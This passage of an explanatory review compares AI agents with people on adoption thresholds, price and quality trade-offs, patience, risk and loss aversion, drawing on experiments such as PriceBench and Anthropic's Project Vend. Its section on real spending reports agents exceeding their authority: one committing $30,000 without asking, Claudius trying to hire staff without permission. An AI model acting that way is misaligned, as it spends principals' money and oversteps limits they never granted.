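| Agent that discounts the cost | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 35% | 80% |
| Agent less attached to the status quo | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 35% | 80% |

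All three agents have half the human threshold. The last two columns, which assume a decisiveness of 1, show how the agents could be told apart. The agent that follows peers more is no more inclined than the human to adopt a policy that nobody supports, but its inclination rises faster as support grows. The other two are more inclined than the human to adopt a policy even when nobody supports it.

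The cost discounter and the agent less attached to the status quo are equally likely to adopt this one policy, but they differ when choosing between policies. Suppose the human's 0.8 consists of 1.8 for the policy's benefits and −1 for its cost, and that the cost discounter counts the cost as only −0.4. If offered the same policy with and without the cost, the human and the agent less attached to the status quo both pick the version without the cost 73% of the time, while the cost discounter picks it 60% of the time.

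A conjoint experiment contains many such comparisons, so Feng and colleagues' data can in principle separate the three explanations for the policies, but only for cost differences within the tested range. Every policy cost at least $4 a month, so the choices show how much a respondent minds paying $19 instead of $4, but not how much it minds paying at all. A general reluctance to pay would instead raise status-quo utility, because a respondent with that reluctance would rather choose nothing than spend money. Tanase and colleagues note that this term can stand for the price or the risk of adopting. A low status-quo utility among agents could therefore reflect indifference to costs, or simply a habit of picking one of the listed items when a prompt presents a list.

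Attribute importance is a poor guide here because it is a share of a total, so a larger share for the social signal leaves less for everything else. Among people, importance was 15.0% for friends' support and 17.4% for cost. If an agent had exactly the human preferences about the policies themselves but cared enough about friends' support to raise its share to 50%, the importance of cost would fall to about 10%, even though the agent would trade off money against every other policy feature just as people do. Someone who looked only at the shares would conclude that the agent cared less about money.

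A better test compares cost with another attribute unrelated to peers, such as the starting year. In the human data, cost was about 0.84 times as important as the starting year (17.4 / 20.8). A much lower ratio in an agent would mean that it gave money less weight relative to delay, regardless of how much weight it gave to friends. Feng and colleagues chart how important cost was to the agents but give no figures for it in their text, which bases its argument on the social signal and the thresholds. They did not directly test the suggestion that agents perceive costs less.

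### What the experiments left out

The messaging apps are the clearest evidence against a purely financial explanation. The agents' thresholds were lower for the apps too, even though the apps were free, so something other than undervaluing price must explain the difference there. It could be the social signal, the appeal of the apps' features, or indifference to the nuisance of learning a new app and persuading others to move. The experiment had no attribute for that nuisance. The closest was the login method, since multi-factor login takes more effort each time, but people preferred it to a simple login, presumably because it is safer.

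Neither experiment varied reputational damage, for example by telling human or AI participants that a policy had embarrassed its supporters or that an app's early users had looked foolish. People may treat the social signal as partly about reputational risk, because someone who does what most friends do is harder to blame, but the experiments can't separate this effect from the usefulness of a popular app.

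Uncertainty did not vary either. Each description stated the features as facts, and no task gave a probability that an app would fail or a policy would be repealed. The closest feature to risk in either experiment was the distance between carbon storage and people's homes, which relates to physical danger.

Running the urn experiment by Lazzaro and colleagues on AI agents would fill this gap. In that experiment, hiding the balls made people wait for more peers. An agent that ignored uncertainty would wait for the same number of peers whether the balls were hidden or visible.

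That experiment also shows why researchers should report thresholds and adoption rates separately. Hiding half of the balls made people 4.2 percentage points more likely to adopt at some level of peer adoption, but it also made adopters wait for more peers to adopt first. A researcher who recorded only whether people ever adopted would have concluded that uncertainty encouraged adoption. Participants whose risk aversion was one standard deviation higher were 5.6 percentage points less likely to adopt.

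### Older adults and care technology

*From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a much smaller comparison, found instead that AI agents simulating older adults were about as willing as 20 real older adults to adopt smart technology for elderly care. Both groups considered eight scenarios, which combined a dense or sparse social network, high or low trust, and the presence or absence of a norm of returning favours. Across the scenarios, the agents' willingness had a correlation of 0.974 with the people's, and the levels were close to equal.

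The agents were somewhat more willing to adopt than the people when conditions were favourable and somewhat less willing when they were not. Greater decisiveness produces this pattern because it pushes every probability away from the middle. If the agents had been readier to adopt in general, they should have been more willing than the people in most of the scenarios.

The agents closely matched the averages but not the rates within each group. When only trust improved, 33.3% of the poorer, less educated people switched to adopting, compared with 16.7% of the corresponding agents. In the group with higher social and economic status, the figures were 66.7% for people and 83.3% for agents. The agents seem to have exaggerated the effect of status. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that they come from very few cases, and eight averages are weak evidence for a correlation.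 The scenarios also did not vary how many others had adopted, so the study cannot be used to estimate a threshold. It does show that models playing human roles are not always readier to adopt than people.

### How agents respond to each additional peer

Feng and colleagues inferred the effect of peers from choices among bundles of attributes, while Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured it directly in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told a model how many of its ten peers, from none to all, had accepted a claim, and asked it to answer "adopt" or "decline". The claims were forecasts that the model could not look up, such as tomorrow's temperature in Boston. They converted the difference between the model's scores for the two words into the probability that it would adopt, rather than sampling answers. The threshold is the number of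 accepting peers at which this probability reaches 50%.

The probability that a model accepted the claim followed an S-shaped curve, staying low while few peers had accepted it and then climbing steeply. The open-weight model Mistral 7B needed 2.1 accepting peers before it accepted a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The fractions come from interpolating between whole numbers of peers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B accepted a plausible forecast after three peers if they were professional meteorologists, but only after 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. When the prompt mentioned a record heat wave in the city, the model needed many more peers before it accepted a forecast of 22°C.

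The persona prompt had the strongest effect. A model told to be trusting of others and highly attuned to them accepted even implausible claims from a single peer, while a model told to be sceptical never accepted any, no matter how many peers did. The standard persona in the other tests was a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it. That wording almost describes a threshold, which may partly explain why the models produced an S-shaped curve. Feng and colleagues' personas gave only demographic facts, so the agents' openness to influence was their own default or their guess about the person.

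The shape of the curves can help separate social influence from the other terms in the threshold formula. In the logit model, a change in resistance moves the curve sideways without changing its steepness, while a change in the weight of the social signal makes it steeper or flatter. When Banerjee and Moghaddas shifted the curves from different conditions so that their thresholds lined up, the curves nearly coincided. The conditions therefore apparently worked mainly by changing resistance, unless changes in decisiveness happened to offset changes in social weight. This is surprising for the source of the claim, since one would expect each better informed peer to carry more weight.

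Banerjee and Moghaddas instead interpret the result as reflecting how well a claim fits the model's prior beliefs. They measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas. A single underlying dimension accounted for 98% of the variation, and adding the separate effects of claim, source and persona predicted the thresholds well (R² of 92%). Results were similar for Mistral and for a second set of claims, about commuting times, although adding the effects predicted Mistral's thresholds less well (80%).

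These findings can't show whether AI agents adopt new things more readily than people, because no people answered the same questions. Both models are also small, and accepting a weather forecast costs nothing and puts nobody's reputation at risk. But researchers could easily use the same method to ask people and agents whether they would buy the same accounting program as the number of similar firms using it rose from zero to ten. How sharply each group's willingness to buy rose with that number would show how much of the difference between them came from peers.

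### What lower thresholds do in a network

Feng and colleagues also simulated how a product spreads through a network of people and AI agents. Each member adopted the product once the share of its contacts who had adopted it reached that member's threshold, which came from the experiments. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of the network, final adoption was 1.14 times the level in an all-human network in one setting and 2.22 times in the other.

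A minority can have such an effect because its adoption raises the share of adopters that other people see among their contacts. If two of a person's ten contacts are AI agents and both adopt early, that person sees 20% adoption before any human contact has adopted. People with thresholds of 0.2 or less then adopt too, which raises the share seen by their own contacts.

How much difference low-threshold agents make depends on the thresholds of the people around them. Lazzaro and colleagues ran similar simulations with the thresholds from their urn experiment. Adoption hardly spread for an urn in which only half of the visible balls were blue, because too few participants would adopt after seeing one or two others do so. The most attractive urn, with all its balls visible, came close to full adoption, so an eager minority could add little. Low-threshold agents should make the biggest difference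 between these extremes, where many people would adopt after others but few would go first.

The simulated increase also rests on assumptions that nobody has tested for AI agents:

- People respond to an agent's adoption as they would to a friend's. The human participants read about the percentage of their friends who had adopted, and they might care much less about the choices of software.
- Everyone follows their threshold exactly. Human choices are noisy. When Tanase and colleagues showed people the same policy task twice, 77% gave the same answer both times. Noise lets some people adopt before their threshold, so an all-human network might spread a product further than the simulation suggests, and the agents would then add less.
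- Thresholds stay fixed while the product spreads, although news of a failure, or of an agent's bad recommendation, could raise them.
- The agents behave like GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI first released in 2022.

For these reasons, the direction of the effect is more credible than the multipliers. If AI agents do have lower thresholds and people pay attention to what agents adopt, adding agents should make products spread further.

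Banerjee and Moghaddas found a related effect in networks containing only AI agents. They gave a belief to a few agents in a network of 30 and queried the model for every later decision. The belief reached an average of 67% of agents when each agent's contacts tended to know one another, compared with 43% when connections were random. This is typical of complex contagion, in which members need reinforcement from several contacts. AI agents could therefore have a lower threshold for adoption than people and still need more than one contact to adopt first.

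They also tested whether agents give up a belief once they hold it. Simulations like those of Lazzaro and colleagues leave this out because their adopters never go back. They added members who would never abandon the belief, raised their share step by step to 40% of the network, and then lowered it to zero. The other agents adopted the belief as the share rose and kept it after these members were gone. The gap between the rising and falling phases was widest for the least plausible claim, which was the hardest to establish but persisted as firmly as the others.

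In the threshold formula, anything an agent has adopted becomes part of its status quo. The surveys by Feng and colleagues measured how readily agents chose none of the new options, but the agents had no existing product to give up. An agent that readily picks a new messaging app in such a survey might still be slow to abandon an accounting program it already uses.

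## Do AI agents give money less weight than people do?

AI agents do not consistently give money less weight than people do. In a shopping experiment, most agents reacted to price more strongly than people did. In hotel bookings, most paid more than people did for quality. Both can be true because an agent that reacts strongly to price can still spend more if it reacts even more strongly to quality.

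### Strong reactions to price, stronger ones to ratings

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in a simulated web shop over more than 80,000 trials. In each trial, an agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and added one to its cart. The prices in a pair differed by at most 50%, and the customer ratings by at most 10 points out of 100. Thirty people chose between the products in the same 50 pairs.

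Among people, the cheaper product had a 9.4-percentage-point advantage. For 13 of the models the advantage was between 15.2 and 34.3 points, and for the other four it was smaller and not statistically significant. Looking only at price, most agents seem to care more about money than people do. But the models also reacted to ratings, usually far more strongly:

| | Advantage of the cheaper product (points) | Advantage of the higher-rated product (points) | Price effect divided by rating effect |
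|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.3 | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 61.8 | 0.4 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 77.6 | 0.2 |

The ratio in the last column roughly removes the effect of decisiveness, as willingness to pay does. All 17 models have a lower ratio than the human participants, so they gave price less weight relative to ratings. But the human ratio is very uncertain. With only 30 participants, neither the price effect nor the rating effect among people was statistically significant, and dividing one noisy estimate by another increases the uncertainty.

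Cherep and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pairs of products that had identical ratings. The price effect grew in most models and reached 93.2 points in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. No people took this version, so that figure is not comparable with the human effect of 9.4 points.

The jump suggests that many agents follow a simple rule of choosing the product with the better rating and considering price only when the ratings are equal. The size of the price gap also mattered little. Even when one product cost twice as much as the other, agents were only modestly more likely to choose the cheaper one. An agent that strictly followed this rule would have no fixed rate for trading money against quality. It would choose the cheaper of two equally rated accounting programs to save $10, but would also pay $10,000 more for a slightly better rating.

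### What a better-rated hotel is worth

PriceBench measures the trade-off more precisely. Kireyev had 28 models complete 3,600 booking tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York City. Five models kept choosing the first listing, and another three reacted too weakly or irregularly to price or reviews for a reliable estimate. At a typical price of $250, the remaining 20 would pay between $68 and $1,071 extra a night for one more point on a ten-point review scale, with a median of $269. Two hotels rarely differ by a full point, but the median model would still pay about $54 extra a night for 0.2 points.

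These differences affect the final bill. On the main set of two-hotel tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393. At those prices, a company booking 1,000 nights a year would spend $146,000 more with Phi-4 Mini.

Kireyev compared the models' choices with their scores on a public index of capability. Higher-scoring models were more decisive (a correlation of 0.63) but had no clear tendency to pay more or less for quality. Models from the same family also differed. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for a review point, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222, and the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, $500.

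Human studies put the value of a review point much lower, at between zero and about $61. That would place even the thriftiest of the 20 models above the human range, but the comparison is rough for several reasons:

- Some of the human figures come from how hotels' prices move with their review scores. A hotel's price depends on its competitors and its empty rooms as well as on what guests would pay.
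- Others come from real online bookings, where people have to search. A traveller who never scrolls down to a better-rated hotel looks like someone who doesn't value ratings. The models saw both hotels side by side with every detail filled in.
- The studies used different review scales, so Kireyev had to convert their results.
- People were spending their own money and had budgets. The models had neither.

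The gap also depends on whether the models reason in writing before choosing. When Kireyev asked five models to do so, Google's Gemma 2 9B ($37) and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B ($56) came within the human range. The other three stayed well above it, at $147 to $281.

All six tested models were willing to pay more for reviews when the client was described as "value-conscious." The models may have taken "value" to mean quality for the price, while many clients would have meant a low bill. A client who used that description to save money would have spent more.

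### Which features the models overpay for

A model that simply gave money less weight than people do would overpay for every feature, not just good reviews. The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues covers six features, so it can be used to check this.

The models overpaid for only some things. The table shows willingness to pay, in Hong Kong dollars per night, when the models had no information about the user. The human figures come from a survey by Masiero and colleagues (2015).

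| | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Each floor higher | 22 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 165 | 304 | 325 |
| Free smartphone | 164 | 128 | 377 | 1,287 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |
| All of these, from 10th to 26th floor | 2,072 | 2,016 | 3,027 | 5,746 |

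All three models valued the view and a higher floor less than people did, and club access and a refundable booking more. Gemini would pay less than people for four of the six features. The last row gives the total value of upgrading from the plainest room to the best one. Gemini would pay almost exactly as much as people for the full upgrade, so it seems to value the features differently without giving money less weight. GPT-4o would pay about 50% more than people. Llama would pay nearly three times as much as people, and it is the only one of the three for which a low weight on money looks like a plausible part of the explanation.

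Some of the differences in preference may be reasonable. A traveller knows how firm her plans are, but an assistant with no information about her doesn't, so it should probably pay extra for the right to cancel. Part of the high value placed on club access comes from its long description, while the view was described in only a few words. Inflation since 2015 does not explain the pattern, because Reusens and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for it.

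### Budgets work like switches

Information about the user changed these valuations far more than the choice of model did. GPT-4o valued club access at HK$160 for a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible and about 80 times as much for a business traveller whose company was paying for everything. Real business travellers valued it only 25% more than real leisure travellers did. The prompts described more extreme situations than "business" and "leisure", so some of this gap is justified, but hardly all of it. When choosing for the student, GPT-4o and Llama took the cheaper room more than 95% of the time, though even a student on a tight budget might pay a few dollars more for a booking she can cancel.

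Past purchases had a similar effect. Reusens and colleagues showed the models three earlier choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room. This multiplied the value the models placed on club access by 6.4 in Llama, 8.5 in GPT-4o and 10 in Gemini. Three cheap choices generally lowered the valuations, but a single cheap choice raised most of GPT-4o's valuations. When the researchers combined the business traveller with three expensive choices, Gemini began to prefer higher prices in themselves, apparently treating expense as something the user wanted.

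Cherep and colleagues found the same behaviour in the web shop. Telling agents that the user was "on a tight budget" made price dominate their choices and largely suppressed the effect of ratings. They compare these user profiles to switches. A person who hears that a client is careful with money would normally give price somewhat more weight and keep considering everything else. The agent's default weight on price therefore matters most when the principal's instructions don't mention money, and a casual remark about the budget can make the agent give price more weight than the principal intended.

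### The user's time and comfort

In hotel bookings, the agent spends money to make the user more comfortable. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse trade, offering the user money to accept discomfort. They told six models to decide on a user's behalf whether to accept offers such as a partial refund for waiting longer at an appointment. They estimated the price of each inconvenience as the payment at which a model accepted half of the time. An agent that gives money little weight should accept an inconvenience for the user only if the payment is high.

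Several models gave money more weight than most people would. Gemini 2.0 Flash priced an hour of the user's waiting time at €0.20, Llama 3.3 70B at €0.96 and DeepSeek V3 at €1.82, compared with €5.32 for GPT-4o and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini and Llama would keep the user waiting for up to five hours for about €1. The user in the scenario had no other plans that day and a comfortable waiting room, but most people would still consider €1 for five hours far too little.

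Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both this study and the hotel study. In the hotel study, it would spend the equivalent of about US$165 a night to give the user a free smartphone. In this study, it would give up an hour of the user's time for less than a euro. The first choice suggests that it gives money too little weight and the second that it gives money too much, so a single low weight on money cannot explain both. It seems more likely that the model has no stable estimate of what a given sum is worth to the user.

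The prices also changed with details that should not matter. Llama's price for the hour's wait was €0.96 in English and above €1,000 in Chinese. When the user asked in the first person for help with the decision, Claude's price fell from €11.09 to €6.74, while Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Some models turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious, a reason unrelated to how much they value money.

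Cedro and colleagues had no human comparison group. People's answers would certainly vary too, depending on their income and patience. The study is better evidence that answers vary between models, and within the same model, than that models differ from people in a particular direction.

### Missing the cheapest offer

An agent can also waste money by overlooking a better price. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper, so a buyer who cared about money at all should have chosen that one. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o failed 25% of the time. Newer models did better, but GPT-4.1 still failed about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. Larger discounts sharply reduced the errors.

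Agents' habit of picking from certain places on the page probably explains much of this. In a second experiment, with varied prices and ratings, Allouah and colleagues calculated that a seller whose product moved from the bottom row of the page to the top could charge roughly twice as much without losing sales when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. A principal would hardly agree to pay double because of a product's position on a screen. The agent loses the money through inattention, and giving price more weight would only partly help. Agents told to ignore position and prioritise price became more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained.

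In the same experiment, a 1% price increase reduced the agents' purchases of a product with a small market share by 1.6% to 2.2%, depending on the model. Allouah and colleagues describe this as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. The agents reacted much more strongly to ratings. An extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 15.4% and 20.3%. It offset a price increase of about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and two thirds with GPT-4.1. In a study of the furniture retailer Wayfair (Magnusson 2022, cited by Cherep and colleagues), an extra half star raised sales by only about 5%.

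The products and methods differ, so the gap is only a rough indication, but it is consistent with the results from the web shop and PriceBench. Agents react to price at least as strongly as people do, and to ratings much more strongly. When agents overspend, this is better explained by the weight they give to ratings than by a lack of concern for money.

Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality, so a principal whose agent pays two thirds more for an extra tenth of a star is probably getting little in return. The agent's choice still may not be a mistake, because agents cannot touch a product or remember the last one they bought, and a rating may be the best evidence they have.

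### Costs that come later

New software often has a low price in the first year and a higher one afterwards, so an agent that neglected the future would adopt too readily. Researchers usually measure patience by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The standard formula is

value today = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

where a higher k means less patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports k for several models on a common questionnaire of 27 such choices. Gemini, Claude and two small Qwen models had values between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. With these numbers, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a typical person and between $93 and $95 to the models.

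Other results conflict with this. Goli and Singh (2024), whom Reusens and colleagues cite, found language models less patient than people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested did not fit standard discounting, because a larger reward for waiting did not reliably make them more willing to wait. Some impatient answers may also be imitations of human subjects. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained its impatient answer by saying it had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because descriptions of these experiments are common in training data.

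All of these studies tested delayed rewards, so whether agents neglect delayed costs is still unknown. People often treat delayed losses differently from delayed gains, and models might too. If agents are as patient about costs as the first set of results suggests they are about rewards, they would give next year's licence fee nearly full weight, which is more than most people would give it.

### When agents spend real money

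All of these experiments were simulations. Stories about agents with access to real money don't settle the question, though some of the losses are dramatic. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a case from the New York Times in which Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford.

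This incident does not show that the agent gave money little weight. It may have judged that speaking at Davos was worth more than $30,000 to a startup founder, and nothing in the account suggests that it knew what he could afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. The clearer failure was that the agent did not ask before committing $30,000 without permission, as an assistant should however good the deal looks. News outlets also favour spectacular stories, and would not have reported on an agent that turned down an overpriced conference.

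In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under its prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money anyway by selling goods below cost and handing out discounts, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

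Part of the problem was bookkeeping. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The first Claudius resembled the agent in the accounting example that underestimated the cost of the move, and better information helped correct the error. But Anthropic also switched to newer models and rewrote the instructions, and the staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

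Claudius was still too generous to customers after it got better information. Anthropic gave it a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Of everything in the trial, these choices come closest to showing that the agents gave little weight to the principal's money, but the agents may instead have given too much weight to pleasing customers. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation and suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

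Claudius made other mistakes about what it was authorized to do. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no permission to hire anyone. The wage was below California's legal minimum, and an agent that was careless with money would have offered more.

Within a year the project had grown into AI-run shops and cafes (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). A Claude-based agent called Luna has run one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, since April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, and soon placed large, unneeded orders. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months just over $60,000 was left and the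 shop had taken in about $20,000.

Luna's pricing errors were the opposite of Claudius's. It charged $48 for a history book that normally costs $25, which probably drove customers away. It was also lenient with its staff, giving generous time off and issuing no warnings for 27 late arrivals. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said that more ruthless models had earned more in tests, which suggests that some of this leniency cost the owner money. The shop's loss is weak evidence of how Luna weighs costs, because new shops often lose money in their first months, the founders had thought an early profit unlikely, and no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison.

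Even an agent that gives money its full weight can get a bad price if it bargains poorly. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude agents $100 each to spend on behalf of 69 employees, who had told Claude in interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking with the employees. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market with other combinations of models. For the same item, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on average paid $2.45 less than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 when buying and got $2.68 more when selling, in a market where the median price was only $12.

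Some owners told their agents to bargain hard, but these instructions made no significant difference to the prices the agents paid or received. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Its mistake was not knowing what he owned, regardless of the price it paid.

The owners could not easily tell when they were getting worse deals. They rated deals made by the weaker and stronger models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one version of the market and the stronger one in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

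## Are AI agents more willing than people to accept risk and uncertainty?

AI agents are not generally more willing than people to take risks. When models know or can estimate the odds, some take more risk than people and others take less. The clearest difference is in how they weigh losses. People give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain, while most recent models give it the same weight or only slightly more. When the odds are unknown, the few models that researchers have tested avoid the gamble more consistently than people do.

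Risk aversion, loss aversion and ambiguity aversion (the dislike of unknown odds) are separate attitudes, so a model can be high on one and low on another. In an early lottery study, *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024), all three models tested were risk-averse, but Claude had comparatively low risk aversion and high loss aversion.

### Some models are bolder than people, others more cautious

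Sun and colleagues used a method that separates perceived risk from the decision, and found that models were close to the human average. They tested six models, each from a different company, on the drone, triage and investment tasks. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 100 human participants ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models' scores fell in a narrow band near the middle.

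Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone but the most cautious in triage and investing, so a firm that had tested it only on the drone would have badly misjudged how it would invest. Grok 4 was also less consistent within a task. In triage, it made its most common decision in only 66% of trials with similar perceived risk, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sun and colleagues left Grok 4 out after seeing that it did not fit, so the perfect agreement among the other five overstates how predictable models are in general.

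The band is narrow partly because there are only six models. If risk attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random will on average span only about half the range that 100 people do. Six models would therefore span a narrower range than 100 people even if models varied just as much as people.

Running a single model many times gives better evidence that agents' choices vary less than people's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players look for food at one of nine locations. Locations further out offer larger rewards but carry a higher risk of attack by a predator, which takes away a fixed number of points. Players know the rewards but have to learn the risk from experience. In the later solo rounds, 764 people chose location 4.94 on average, and 100 agents run on Llama 3.3 70B without a persona chose 4.26. The agents'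 choices varied only about half as much as the people's.

The model and people both earned between 11 and 12 points per round, so the model's caution did not lower its score relative to people's. But agents with a risk-seeking persona earned 14.7, which suggests that both the model and people would have earned more by taking more risks.

GPT-4o was far more cautious than people when it had to imitate them. In Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, two OpenAI models answered lottery questions as survey respondents from four cities, with each real person's age, gender, education and income in the prompt. Song and colleagues summarised the choices with a standard formula for the utility of winning an amount x:

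U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

If r is zero, the decision maker cares only about the average payoff. The higher r is, the more risk-averse the decision maker.

| Average r | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The differences in risk aversion are large. A coin flip between 0.50 and 20, the lowest and highest prizes in the Sydney lotteries, pays 10.25 on average. A decision maker with the average human risk parameter r for Sydney would value this flip the same as a sure 7.33. With o1-mini's r, the sure amount falls to 5.60, and with GPT-4o's, it falls to 1.72. Only o1-mini in Hong Kong was less risk-averse than the people it imitated.

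Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found that in one of their tasks GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more risk-averse on average than the 120 human players, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 were less so. In this task, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet part of their points on that box's colour.

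The models also adjusted their bets to the odds much less than people did. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people bet only about 25% of their points, but bet far more as the odds improved. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds. This earned them the highest total scores, because betting on the more common colour gains points on average even with a six-to-four split.

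A firm should be wary of copying that strategy. A player who bets 90% at six to four loses nearly everything four times in ten. When losses carry over to the next bet, the Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If a correct bet wins its own stake, that is 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one. The human players, who scored lower, were closer to this pattern than the two boldest models were.

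### Losses weigh less

The strongest evidence that models treat losses differently from people comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Nine models chose between coin-flip gambles and sure amounts, with gains and losses of up to £12. Marks and Vollberg used these choices to estimate each model's loss aversion, λ (lambda), which is the number by which a decision maker multiplies a loss before comparing it with a gain. At a λ of 1, losses and gains count equally. The models' estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. The study had no human participants, but the classic estimate for people is 2.25, and a recent estimate pooled from many studies is 1.96.

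Still, all the models except GPT-4o mini usually took the sure amount when it equaled the gamble's average payoff. This is weaker evidence of risk aversion than it seems, because a risk-averse person wants extra money for taking a risk, and five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher. These five seem to have used safety mainly to break ties between equal average payoffs.

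A lower λ can turn a rejection into an adoption. Suppose a firm is considering a new scheduling tool that has equal chances of gaining it $120,000 or losing it $100,000. Ignoring other attitudes to risk, its value to the decision maker is

value = 0.5 × gain − 0.5 × λ × loss

| λ | Value (thousands of dollars) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (roughly the human figure) | 60 − 100 = −40 | Reject |
| 1.59 (highest model estimate) | 60 − 79.5 = −19.5 | Reject |
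| 1.1 | 60 − 55 = +5 | Adopt |
| 0.88 (lowest model estimate) | 60 − 44 = +16 | Adopt |

The decision changes at a λ of 1.2, which lies inside the models' range, so different models would make different decisions about this tool. Kimi K2.5 might also decide differently from one setting to another, because its estimated λ ranged from 1.07 to 1.28 depending on whether it was shown the gambles one at a time, with its earlier answers, or all together.

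Low loss aversion could also lower an adoption threshold. A manager who values the tool at −40 will adopt it only if enough other firms do so to make up for that shortfall. An agent that values it at +5 would adopt it before any other firm did, even if the agent estimated every cost correctly and gave no extra weight to its peers.

Whether this harms the principal depends on how many such gambles they take. The tool gains $10,000 on average. A large company that made 100 independent decisions like this one would have about an 82% chance of coming out ahead, so it should want its agent to have a λ close to 1. A firm of sixty people that makes one such decision in ten years has an even chance of losing $100,000, which it may not survive. Marks and Vollberg describe a similar dilemma, in which an agent that maximises average payoff will make bets that its loss-averse users find unacceptable,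 while one that adopts their preferences will give up money on average.

The models also rated how winning or losing each amount would feel. When a model rated one outcome at a time, it usually gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and equally large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models also rated all outcomes together, this difference disappeared or slightly reversed. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices, and they concerned the model's own supposed feelings, not a user's. But they are a reason to be careful with an agent that judges software by imagining success and failure separately.

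Other studies found more loss aversion. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked four older models a standard question about loss aversion 100 times each. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never gave the loss-averse answer typical of people, while Claude 3 Opus gave it 66 times and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88 times.

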